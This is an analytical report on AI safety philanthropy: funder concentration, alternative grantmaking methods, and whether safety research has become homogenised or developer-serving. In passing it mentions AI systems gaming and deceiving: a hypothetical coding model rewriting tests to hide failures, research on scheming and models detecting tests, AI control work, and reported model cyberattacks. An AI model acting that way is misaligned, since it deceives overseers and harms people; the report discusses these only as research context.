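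A fuller count for 2026 would have to rely on a database that lacks the largest grants. As of 1 November, Manifund had found $287 million of 2026 grants in the two relevant lists. The lists omitted grants to Resolution, Redwood and Jacob Tsimerman's institute totaling more than $240 million, including $10 million for the institute. Resolution aims to scale up rigorous alignment research, and Tsimerman's institute is meant to draw mathematicians into the field, so a count without these grants could badly understate the funder's support for theory.

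Other sources have different weaknesses. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the topic labels in its Trace database and that they may be inaccurate. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg labelled the projects and mentors of four training programmes by research theme. This measures what senior researchers want newcomers to work on, and it counts a cheap three-month project the same as an expensive one.

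### The case for a second large funder

If one funder gives most of the money, the simplest remedy is another funder of similar size. Advocates of this view would rather have a second funder as big as Coefficient Giving than have Coefficient Giving double in size. They don't want it to shrink, and many of them think highly of its staff. Some advise wealthy donors for a living and would gain business from new foundations, which is a reason to check their argument but not to dismiss it.

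Their main concern is dependence. When an organisation gets most of its money from one funder, its survival can depend on a single grantmaker's uncertain judgement. Its managers then have reason to consider what that funder will think of a strategy before they choose it. This is the anticipatory conformity described earlier, and it can occur without any threat or hint from the funder.

Every grantmaker also has blind spots, and a dominant funder's blind spots become the field's. The funder can try to reduce this problem by hiring people who disagree, but colleagues share a budget, a strategy and a boss, while grantmakers in separate organisations can act on their disagreements. If two funders both think the same answer to a question is 60% likely to be right, it is useful for one of them to fund work based on the less likely answer.

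A single funder can also fail. The collapse of the FTX Foundation in 2022 badly damaged the causes it supported, even though it supplied a fairly small share of their funding. Another foundation would protect grantees against a scandal or a change of heart at Coefficient Giving. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's money is heavily exposed to AI. If the new foundation's money were too, it would offer less protection against a stock market crash.

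A more practical argument is that few teams handle both large and small grants well. A $100 million grant deserves months of checks that would make no sense for a $100,000 one. Coefficient Giving's AI grants range from $12,000 to $160 million. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the launch post for a public database of projects seeking money, describes many small projects and independent researchers that established funders miss because of their thresholds or networks. In its first round, grantmaking.ai divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applicants, or fewer than 6%.

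Coefficient Giving has begun to divide up this work. In September 2026 it handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, which by November had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000. BlueDot decides quickly and makes grants of a size that suits individuals. But Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025 and further money to support the transferred programme, so the transfer has added a decision-maker but not an independent source of money.

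The last part of the case is that a dominant funder chooses which fields and organisations to investigate, and smaller donors who can't afford their own research often follow its assessments. A project the dominant funder never considers may then look unpromising to everyone, even though nobody has evaluated it.

### What could go wrong with more funders

Advocates of a second large funder accept that it would have drawbacks. One is the unilateralist's curse. When any of several funders can back a project alone, the most optimistic one effectively decides, so a harmful project can get funded if just one of them misjudges it.

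Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of mistakenly backing a certain harmful project, and a 40% chance of backing a certain valuable but unusual one. If five funders judge independently and any of them can pay, the chance that the harmful project gets money is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The same calculation gives the valuable project 92%. Other arrangements give different results:

| Who decides | Harmful project gets money | Valuable unusual project gets money |
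|---|---|---|
| One funder | 10% | 40% |
| Any one of five independent funders | 41% | 92% |
| A majority of five independent funders | 1% | 32% |
| Five funders who always agree | 10% | 40% |

The best arrangement depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A bad grant to study the internals of a small model mostly wastes money, so the field should accept more bad grants of this kind to avoid missing good ones. More funders should have to agree before a project goes ahead if it might publish a method for evading safeguards. Requiring a majority of funders to approve every project would protect the field from harm, but it would give an unusual idea a lower chance of funding than it would have with a single funder.

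Five funders are enough to quadruple the risk in this example, so the common answer that there would only ever be a few large funders, probably fewer than fifteen, is not very reassuring by itself. Sharing information helps more. A funder that turns a project down because it is dangerous can tell the others why, and they can still decide for themselves. A lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

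New funders would also need staff, especially for active grantmaking. Coefficient Giving employs more people on AI safety than the other 12 funders in the table combined, so a rival of equal size would have to more than double the number working outside Coefficient Giving. A new foundation would be tempted to hire from existing ones, which wouldn't increase the total number of experienced grantmakers. If it hired beginners, its early grants would probably be worse.

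Two funders may also pay for the same thing by accident, or each spend weeks investigating the same applicant. These problems seem manageable, because funders can compare lists before they send money. The shortage of staff is harder to fix, and is the strongest reason to expect that a second large funder would take years to become a good one.

### Coefficient Giving's own call for more funders

Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, agrees that the field needs others and gives several reasons in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient Giving's staff consider outstanding, such as support for some conservative groups working on AI policy. Many policy organisations have more influence when their funders fit their politics or region. Coefficient Giving also thinks the whole field has too little money, with climate philanthropy about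 twenty times as large.

Coefficient Giving also admitted that others could correct its blind spots. It had been slow to act on its view that better AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime. The other fund was tiny by comparison, but it helped because it had reached a different decision and had money to act on it.

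Coefficient Giving estimated that it could typically recommend grants to other donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants Good Ventures was making. It was trying to attract donors when it wrote this, and nobody can measure the benefits of such grants well enough to check the estimate. Even so, it was admitting that one donor's preferences left some grants unfunded that were better than some he and his wife were funding through Good Ventures.

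New donors would not necessarily bring new judgement, however. Coefficient Giving was already advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and offers to build a portfolio of grants for each. A donor who follows that advice gives a conservative policy group a second source of money, which may be what the group needs, but doesn't help a technical researcher whose idea Coefficient Giving dislikes. But Coefficient Giving also refers donors to Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which make their own grant decisions.

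Many grantees want Good Ventures to supply less than half of their income. An organisation with that rule can accept roughly one extra dollar from Good Ventures for every extra dollar it raises elsewhere. If it does, a new donor makes the organisation larger without much reducing its dependence on Good Ventures.

### Do the funders think alike?

More independent funders would add little variety if they all had the same outlook, as the last row of the table of decisions shows. Grantmakers' backgrounds are one indication of a shared outlook. Before Open Philanthropy changed its name, a critic who had run an AI policy advocacy group looked up the staff working on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. None seemed to have made grants at a foundation outside effective altruism. Those with the closest experience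 were a former fundraising director, three people who had worked at mainstream charities for several years, and two who had worked at such charities briefly.

The critic blamed this for informal decisions. The AI safety funders mostly relied on grantmakers' overall judgement, whereas many foundations and public agencies publish a scoring sheet, so applicants know how many points each achievement is worth and outsiders can dispute the weights. The critic's own group had depended on such donors and never learned what they expected of it, so the critic was well informed but not neutral.

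A shared career path is weak evidence of shared opinions about research. A biologist from the Gates Foundation might know more about scoring sheets but still copy Coefficient Giving's views on interpretability because she has none of her own. Published criteria can also narrow a field, because applicants write their proposals to score well on them.

The funders also have more direct connections through their staff and advisers. JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. The programme's former head left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it sent most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, where some of its managers planned to continue making grants.

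These funders have different priorities. Jaan Tallinn's stated priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, off-switches and liability laws. Macroscopic is interested in the welfare of AI systems and how they might cooperate. Astralis is interested in safety work in Asia and Europe, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. The funders therefore overlap most in whom they know and trust. That could still hurt a researcher outside those networks, even one whose topic several funders like.

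Funders also differ in purpose. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, written after the frontier developers announced their joint AI Safety Fund in 2023, argued that companies favour research suited to their strengths, such as testing large models for dangerous abilities. It called alignment theory, adversarial robustness and interpretability of small models neglected. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, later gave four of its eight stars to adversarial machine learning but discouraged some theoretical work. It therefore helped fill one gap left by the companies but widened another, so the variety of funders may matter as much as their number.

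### Letting more people decide

A donor who doesn't want to set up a foundation can still share funding decisions with other people. The most developed method is the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses. Several part-time recommenders read the applications and estimate how much good each additional sum would do at each organisation. The value usually falls as an organisation gets more money. The funder decides how much money each recommender gets to allocate. Software then allocates each recommender's budget in small steps, with each step going to the organisation where that recommender thinks the money would do the most good, given what all the recommenders have already funded. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates before the funder makes the final decision.

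As an illustration, suppose Ann and Ben each direct $200,000, and each of three projects can use up to $200,000. They score what the first and second $100,000 would achieve:

| Project | Ann's scores | Ben's scores | Result if they average their scores | Result if each spends in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9, then 8 | 6, then 4 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Y | 0, then 0 | 8, then 5 | nothing | $100,000 |
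| Z | 7, then 6 | 6, then 3 | $200,000 | $100,000 |

Ann funds X first, which she scores 9, and Ben funds Y, which he scores 8. Ann then gives X its second $100,000, but Ben now prefers starting Z, which he scores 6, to giving Y more money, which he scores 5. If they had averaged their scores instead, Y would have received nothing because Ann scored it zero. The S-process lets one convinced recommender fund a project that another thinks is worthless, while directing both recommenders' money away from a project that already has enough.

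This protects minority views, but only those held by the recommenders, and the funder chooses the recommenders and can ignore their advice. Manifund attributes about a sixth of the $63 million in the 2026 main round to a "Synthetic Mean Recommender". Judging by its name, this is an average of the other recommenders, which would weaken the protection somewhat.

That round was also hard to predict and to run. It had twelve recommenders in three tracks, and the Freedom Track came to $31 million, when the organisers had expected it to distribute $2–4 million. The chief executive of the company that runs the process acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from evaluators, and said that some applications that evaluators had recommended did not go forward. The company has since asked a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on disputed grants. The panel may catch harmful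 projects, but it also brings back some of the pressure towards consensus that the S-process was good at avoiding.

Lightcone Commons opened a faster version of this process to many funders. Its evaluators can recommend organisations that never applied, and they earn 2% of the money that funders entrust to them. Funders who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to their giving in that round. If one is giving $10 million and another $5 million, they pay $200,000 and $100,000 towards a $300,000 project. This removes much of the incentive to wait for somebody else to pay, and prevents double funding.

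Regranting is simpler because each person with a budget can spend it without asking a committee. Around 40 people hold budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fast Speculation Grants. One of these grants guarantees a project a place in the fund's next main round, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. In effect, an applicant has to persuade only one of these people to get into the main round. If all 40 read an unusual proposal and each had an independent 5% chance of liking it, the chance that at least one would like it is 87%.

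Regranting is subject to the unilateralist's curse, in which one regranter can fund a harmful project that the others would reject. Small budgets help limit the harm. The range of views that regranting adds depends on whom the donor picks, since forty regranters from the same circle may differ less than four from different professions.

A partial lottery goes further by leaving some decisions to chance. Reviewers reject weak proposals, sometimes pick a few clear winners, and draw the remaining winners at random from the proposals that are good enough. New Zealand's Health Research Council and the British Academy have used partial lotteries, but Manifund lists no AI safety funder that does. At grantmaking.ai, reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, and 33 projects got money. If 33 winners had been drawn at random from the endorsed applications, each of those applications would have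 had a 36% chance.

In a funding lottery, once a proposal is good enough to enter the draw, the applicant gains nothing by making it more appealing to reviewers. That would weaken anticipatory conformity, though reviewers would still decide what counts as good enough. A lottery also ignores what reviewers know about which of the acceptable proposals is best. It needs a pool of applications, so it can't replace active grantmaking.

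Public money offers a different kind of independence. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project covers interpretability and control, but also fields well outside machine learning, including complexity theory, cryptography, game theory and cognitive science. Those fields have their own academic communities, whose members mostly don't depend on AI safety donors and can bring assumptions from their own disciplines.

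The institute runs the competition, but AI companies and philanthropies help to pay for it, alongside UK Research and Innovation (the government's research funder) and Canada's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI contributes about a fifth of the total, and the institute has not published what most of the others contribute. A public body with its own topics gives applicants a separate place to apply, whoever supplies the money. How independent it remains will depend on whether the companies let the institute choose topics and winners, and whether the government would keep the fund going if they withdrew.

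## Whether outside research has become too alike

Regranting, lotteries and a second large funder would all bring more variety into AI safety research. How much the field needs them depends on how alike its research has become.

The charge of homogenisation applies only when research is more alike than the evidence justifies. Several harmless kinds of similarity can look like this. Researchers may agree because they have all seen the same good evidence. A topic may be fashionable at conferences for two years and then fade, which wastes some effort but doesn't eliminate other ideas. Researchers in a young field may also focus on a few problems for a while because they need shared tools and colleagues who can check their work.

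A critic who says that funders and developers have homogenised outside research has to defend four claims:

- researchers' topics have converged
- funders and recommendation lists caused much of the convergence
- the evidence did not warrant it
- a more varied field would have done better.

### How varied the research is

The most complete surveys of the field are annual reviews that try to list every active research agenda. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which Coefficient Giving paid for, sorts about 800 papers and posts. The reviewers spent around two hours on each entry, left out policy and misuse, and acknowledged that they mostly covered work that is already easy to write up.

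The agendas vary a lot in size. More than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, work on adjusting models after their initial training, while between 10 and 50 work on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Coverage of the field's classic problems is uneven too. The database behind *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six to corrigibility, which is whether an AI system will let people correct it or switch it off. Corrigibility may be neglected, or few people may see how to start on it.

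Gavin, who compiled an earlier edition covering 2023, wrote that the active research agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field. This suggests that the field isn't stuck on a fixed set of topics, although researchers could all have moved together from one set to another.

Work on AI control, meaning safeguards against hostile models, has spread since 2023. In Arb Research's edition for that year, control evaluations were the project of one nonprofit, Redwood Research, with perhaps ten staff and money from Open Philanthropy. By 2025, Arb also listed the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic under control. This is a kind of convergence, but the idea went from an outside nonprofit to the developers, which is the opposite of what critics of recommendation lists describe.

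The reviews can't show whether research has become more or less varied, because their categories changed. The 2023 edition divided research into understanding models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, and theory. The 2025 edition separated methods that look inside a model from methods that don't.

A search outside the usual forums finds a much broader field. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383 papers. They sorted these into eight types of risk, of which noisy or unusual data was the most common and undesirable behavior the least. The undesirable behavior category included resistance to correction and the few papers that discussed human extinction directly.

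They did not cover LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or most preprints, where much of the donor-funded community publishes. Many of the papers they did cover, such as those on classifying noisy images, were probably not funded by AI safety donors. The research Coefficient Giving pays for could therefore have narrowed even if all their numbers are right.

Researchers' impressions are mixed. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Eight called the field too insular, and four said its members did too little independent thinking. Yet McLean found more disagreement on basic questions than he had expected. He interviewed nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older organisation with unusually pessimistic views, so his sample may have understated the disagreement.

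### How closed the community is

Insularity can make research more alike even if nobody sets out to fund similar work. An article in Transformer about this insularity describes funders, researchers and company staff who live and work in the same few buildings in a few cities, and sometimes date one another. The researchers often publish on forums because journals and conferences are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers why they avoided academic venues, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

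Transformer's most specific example concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. A group of researchers found that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers claiming to observe it. The group compared this with research on ape language 50 years ago, when researchers who hoped for a result read too much into what the animals did. The group took scheming seriously and wanted stricter experiments. They objected to shared assumptions, which can persist even when people study many different topics.

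*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the shared outlook to online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, which reinforce one another. Donors fund much of this, but a student can pick up the outlook from a reading group without seeing a call for grant proposals.

The best numbers on insularity come from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which reported that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned with bias, fairness and accountability. If researchers had picked co-authors at random, about half of collaborations would have done so. The study selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It used keywords to label each author as safety, ethics or mixed,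 then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

This overstates the divide, because it seems to leave out the mixed authors, who made up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller also reported that safety authors worked with other safety authors 73.5% of the time, and that the figure for ethics authors was 68.2%. Those percentages imply 2.77 pairs within safety and 2.14 within ethics for every pair that crossed between them:

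(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%

The overall figure comes out exactly, with no room for collaborations that involved a mixed author.

Some of the study's other results are less striking when compared with chance. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but this fell only to 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Among safety-ethics pairs, 16.9% could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. The separation is real but moderate. It also reveals little about variety within safety research, although people who rarely write with researchers in the closest field have fewer chances to hear their assumptions questioned.

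None of this compares the variety of outside research before and after the large funders arrived, so the claim that topics have converged remains plausible but untested.

### Searching under the streetlight

Some critics think the convergence is obvious and want to explain it. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth compared the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He thought most of his colleagues worked on problems because they were easy and neglected the ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He didn't argue for this in the essay, but linked to earlier posts containing the arguments.

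His main explanation is a selection effect. Two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realises she is making no progress, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge the answer. He gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. After enough rounds of this, most of the people left in the field are those who, like Bob, work on problems that yield small results.

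In the earlier example of selection, funders preferred one method to another. In Wentworth's account, funders need no opinion about topics, because they only have to reward visible progress, which is much easier to measure than whether the work makes anyone safer. He accepted that the easy problems might be the right ones, since the same selection would happen whether or not they were.

He described companies selecting ideas in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to be the first to build powerful AI also needs a safety strategy, and consults two experts. One thinks safety is incompatible with racing. The other's views leave some room for racing, so the company adopts a version of them that leaves even more.

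Wentworth also thought that individuals flinch from hard problems and then find reasons for working on easier ones. But he mostly blamed recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which he thought brought in students without enough technical skill to start on the hardest problems. He wanted people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, working in a mostly separate community. If he is right, a funder couldn't fix the problem by changing its list of topics, because the people it paid would still drift towards whatever they could make progress on.

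Wentworth praised ILIAD, a theory conference, for gathering people who could make progress on the hard problems. One of its organisers was flattered but ambivalent, sharing some of his worries but thinking it unfair to dismiss so much solid work, including debate and efforts to decode models. In the organiser's view, demonstrations of dangerous behaviour might be dull science, but they probably influenced policy more than long conceptual essays did. The organiser also feared that antagonising mainstream researchers would make it harder to win support for theory, which might arrive too late to help anyway.

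Other readers reviewed the essay on LessWrong a year or more later. One thought that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was sensible prioritisation, because a problem ten times as important is still a worse choice for a researcher who is twenty times less likely to make progress on it. The reader also noted that most work in many fields is poor, so a low average in alignment needs no special explanation. Another disliked the habit of psychoanalysing opponents instead of answering their arguments. A third found the account of flinching insightful, but thought people could do excellent work by following their curiosity.

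A simpler explanation for the move from theory to experiments is that experiments became possible. Researchers who all gain a new tool at the same time will tend to use it, whoever funds them. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told McLean that theory had been the best option when there were no capable general-purpose models to test. By the time of the interview, he thought the best work was all empirical. Nine of McLean's 17 experts also thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments.

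Wentworth's selection model is plausible, and the replies don't refute it, but he supported it with invented characters and his own experience rather than records of what real newcomers did. In the discussion with the organiser, one theorist offered a more careful version of his complaint, which could be true even if every Bob is doing something useful. The theorist said that practical safety work is valuable, but so many people now do it that the next researcher would add more by working on theory.

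### The rise and partial retreat of mechanistic interpretability

Critics who think developers and funders steer the field most often cite mechanistic interpretability, the decoding of a model's internal algorithms. Gavin estimated that roughly 80 people were working on its most ambitious form by 2023. He suspected that this was already enough people, though he called the work an excellent way into the field, with plenty of ready-made projects for beginners. Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular direction among McLean's experts, with six in favour and two against.

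Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, thought the popularity of mechanistic interpretability had little to do with results. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he wrote that attention to the field should depend on its track record and not be "primarily a function of the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

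In a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes, the interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more relaxed account of why academics who study language models had taken up the subject: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." In their account, both money and demand from students matter.

Hendrycks's claim about grantmakers is the weaker half of his complaint. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy starred only one of the seven areas in its group on model transparency. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy when McLean interviewed her, wanted more effort to go into testing models from the outside, relative to mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks offered another explanation, that mathematically minded researchers are drawn to the ideal of a complete, detailed understanding. He also had his own approach to promote, representation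 engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons at once.

Anthropic's influence is more plausible. The company had a well-known interpretability team, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in April 2025 calling for more work on the subject. But outsiders also helped write the agenda. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) set out what remained to be done. Its two lead authors worked at Apollo Research, and their co-authors came from MIT, Harvard and several nonprofits as well as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

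It is harder to say whether the evidence warranted so much interest. Hendrycks listed disappointing results from a decade of research. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. One neuron in a language model seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried a different set of sentences. Google DeepMind researchers needed months to trace how one large model did a single task, and their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

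Supporters knew that the work might fail. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told McLean that it belonged in the "big if true" category, and Hubinger thought nothing else could reliably rule out a deceptive model. Research that will probably fail can still be reasonable to pursue if the benefits of success would be very large, so the later disappointments don't prove that too many people were working on it in 2023.

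Google DeepMind's interpretability team began moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering in March 2025. It gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, its main method for finding the concepts inside a model, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. In December 2025 Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues announced the change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would now work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measure its progress by experiment.

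Anthropic followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team had shifted from trying to understand models fully to safety work likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. Newer models also did more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers more urgently needed ways to monitor them from the inside. Anthropic's models had also misbehaved in ways that needed investigation, including cyberattacks on real people and systems.

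Google DeepMind's first step doesn't fit the description of herding, in which researchers copy one another whatever their own results show. Its team cut back after a poor result and did not reverse course when Amodei called for more interpretability a month later. Anthropic did influence the larger change in December, but through a study. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

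The rise looks more like herding than the retreat does. Beginners joined partly because projects were waiting for them, and academics partly because students and grants were available. At least inside the two companies, people retreated mostly because of what they had learned.

Outside researchers have less reason to make Anthropic's latest change than Anthropic did. They have no products to monitor and no incidents to explain within a month, and some can spend ten years on a project. If they abandon ambitious interpretability during 2027 because it keeps failing, they will have learned something about the method, but if they leave mainly because Anthropic did, that would be better evidence of its power over the agenda than anything that happened as the subject became popular.

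### When variety is worth having

The last of the critics' four claims is that a more varied field would have done better, but no such field existed for comparison. Philosophers of science have used models to study whether variety helps a field. Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), pointed out that the best choice for each scientist can be a poor choice for the group. If everybody works on the most promising method and it fails, nobody has been working on another method that might succeed.

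Suppose 20 researchers can work on either of two methods, and exactly one of the methods can solve their problem. Method A has a 70% chance of being the right one and method B 30%. Each researcher who works on the right method has an independent 20% chance of solving the problem. If *n* researchers choose A, the group's chance of success is

0.7 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.8²⁰⁻ⁿ).

| How the researchers divide | On A | On B | Chance of success |
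|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone backs the likelier method | 20 | 0 | 69% |
| Everyone seeks personal credit | 16 | 4 | 86% |
| Best division for the group | 12 | 8 | 90% |

In the middle row, everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of getting the credit, so a few researchers prefer the less crowded method. Kitcher argued that ambition can therefore divide labour better than a pure wish to back the truth. A funder can easily undo this by paying only for method A. Everyone then works on A again, as in the top row, even though the funder is correct that A is more promising.

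Variety helps much less when the evidence strongly favours one method. If method A had a 95% chance of being right, putting everyone on it would give a 94% chance of success, and the best division of researchers between methods would raise that only to 95%. Much of the disagreement over homogenisation is therefore about how confident to be in current methods. Wentworth would give them a low chance of being right, while a researcher who expects today's experiments to carry over to future systems would give them a high one.

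Kevin Zollman showed that communication can also reduce variety too soon. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he simulated scientists choosing between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist used the method that seemed better, shared the results with some colleagues, and learned from theirs. When everyone saw all the results, an unlucky run early on could persuade the whole group to drop the better method. They then produced no new evidence about it and never discovered the mistake. Groups with fewer connections learned more slowly but reached the right answer more often, because an unlucky run was less likely to make everyone drop the better method.

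Zollman later illustrated this with stomach ulcers. Some doctors suspected early on that bacteria caused them. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea for about thirty years, until new work showed it was right.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, found that the advantage of fewer connections appears mainly when learning is hard: the group is small, the experiments are small, and the two methods are nearly as good as each other. Larger experiments quickly reduce the danger. A method that works 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of failing in most of 10 trials, but less than a 2% chance of failing in most of 100.

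AI safety is probably a field where researchers who share results freely risk abandoning a good method too early. Its core community is small and reads the same forums, and its experiments rarely settle questions as large as whether anyone can fully understand a neural network. Cutting researchers off from one another would reduce the risk but slow a field that may have little time. Zollman found that stubbornness also protects a group. Scientists who start with strong opinions keep testing a method after others have dropped it, so the group can share its results freely without giving up too early. Wentworth and the theorists he admires may be useful to the field for this reason even if they are wrong, as long as somebody pays them to continue.

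## Whether outside research serves the developers' products

Outside AI safety research could be varied and still mostly serve the companies that build AI. Critics who think this is the case often complain that the research is "useful to developers", which can mean that it makes an AI system safer, helps a product sell, or makes a company look responsible.

A single result from outside research can make a model safer and also benefit its developer. Suppose an academic finds that a coding model sometimes hides its failures by rewriting the tests its code has to pass, and works out how to train most of this behavior away. The model becomes safer, because a system that cheats on software tests might also cheat on the checks people use to control it. It also becomes easier to sell, because customers want code that works. And the company can cite the paper in the safety report for its next model.

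Small changes to the example show that profit and safety don't always go together. If the training only taught the model to cheat in ways nobody noticed, the product might still sell better and the company would still look responsible, but the model would be more dangerous. If the academic had found that no known training removes the habit, regulators could use that finding to keep the model out of hospitals, and the company would lose sales. A company's profit from research is therefore poor evidence of whether the research made anyone safer.

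The criticism that outside safety research serves developers' products depends on four claims. The first is that developers have commercial reasons to want some research more than other research. The second is that outsiders mostly do the research developers want. The third is that they do it because developers influence them, and would otherwise have studied something else. The fourth is that this is bad for safety, because the work brings dangerous AI closer or because better work goes undone.

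Few people would dispute the first claim. Anthropic openly chose the problems on its list by asking what developers would find useful, though "useful" could have had any of the three senses. The other claims need evidence.

### What companies and universities publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared what AI companies and universities study. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

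To find safety research, Strauss and colleagues first kept papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "bias", "alignment" or "evaluation". They then used an OpenAI model to remove papers that weren't about safety or reliability and to sort the remaining 1,178 into eight categories. They name this model inconsistently, so the sorting would be hard to repeat exactly. For most of their counts, they split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half an OpenAI paper.

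Company research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did most of the influential work on ethics and bias. The companies' generative AI papers received about 120,000 citations, compared with 79,000 for the universities' papers, although the universities had published more than twice as many.

The best-known result concerns problems that arise once people are using AI, such as bad medical advice, misinformation and manipulation. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with these high-stakes areas. They reached those figures by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, and the percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, not only of the safety papers. The search found 67 of 1,527 company papers and 217 of 3,578 university papers. Dividing their counts for each topic by the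 same totals gives a more detailed picture:

| Topic | Company papers | Share of company total | University papers | Share of university total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
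| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

These searches were crude. They counted any paper that mentioned clinicians as medical, even if it had nothing to do with safety, and the model had classified only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers as safety research. They would also have missed relevant papers that used other words.

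Part of the pattern looks commercial. Companies devoted about twice the share of their papers to accuracy that universities did, and customers notice when a chatbot invents facts or writes broken code. Universities devoted almost three times the share to misinformation that companies did. But the shares for persuasion and addiction are almost the same, even though research on them could threaten a company's revenue more directly than research on most of these topics. With so few papers, a handful more from either group would change that comparison.

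The overall gap between companies and universities is small, which weakens any explanation based purely on corporate incentives. If the companies had covered these areas at the universities' rate, they would have published about 93 papers in just over five years instead of 67. In a rough check of the testing papers, the share that dealt in any depth with AI in use was also about the same for companies and universities, at only about 15% to 35%.

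Something must therefore keep academics away from these problems too. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold the records of how people use their products and rarely share them. An academic who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier usually can't look at the conversations. Controlling access to this data gives companies a form of power separate from their choices about what to publish.

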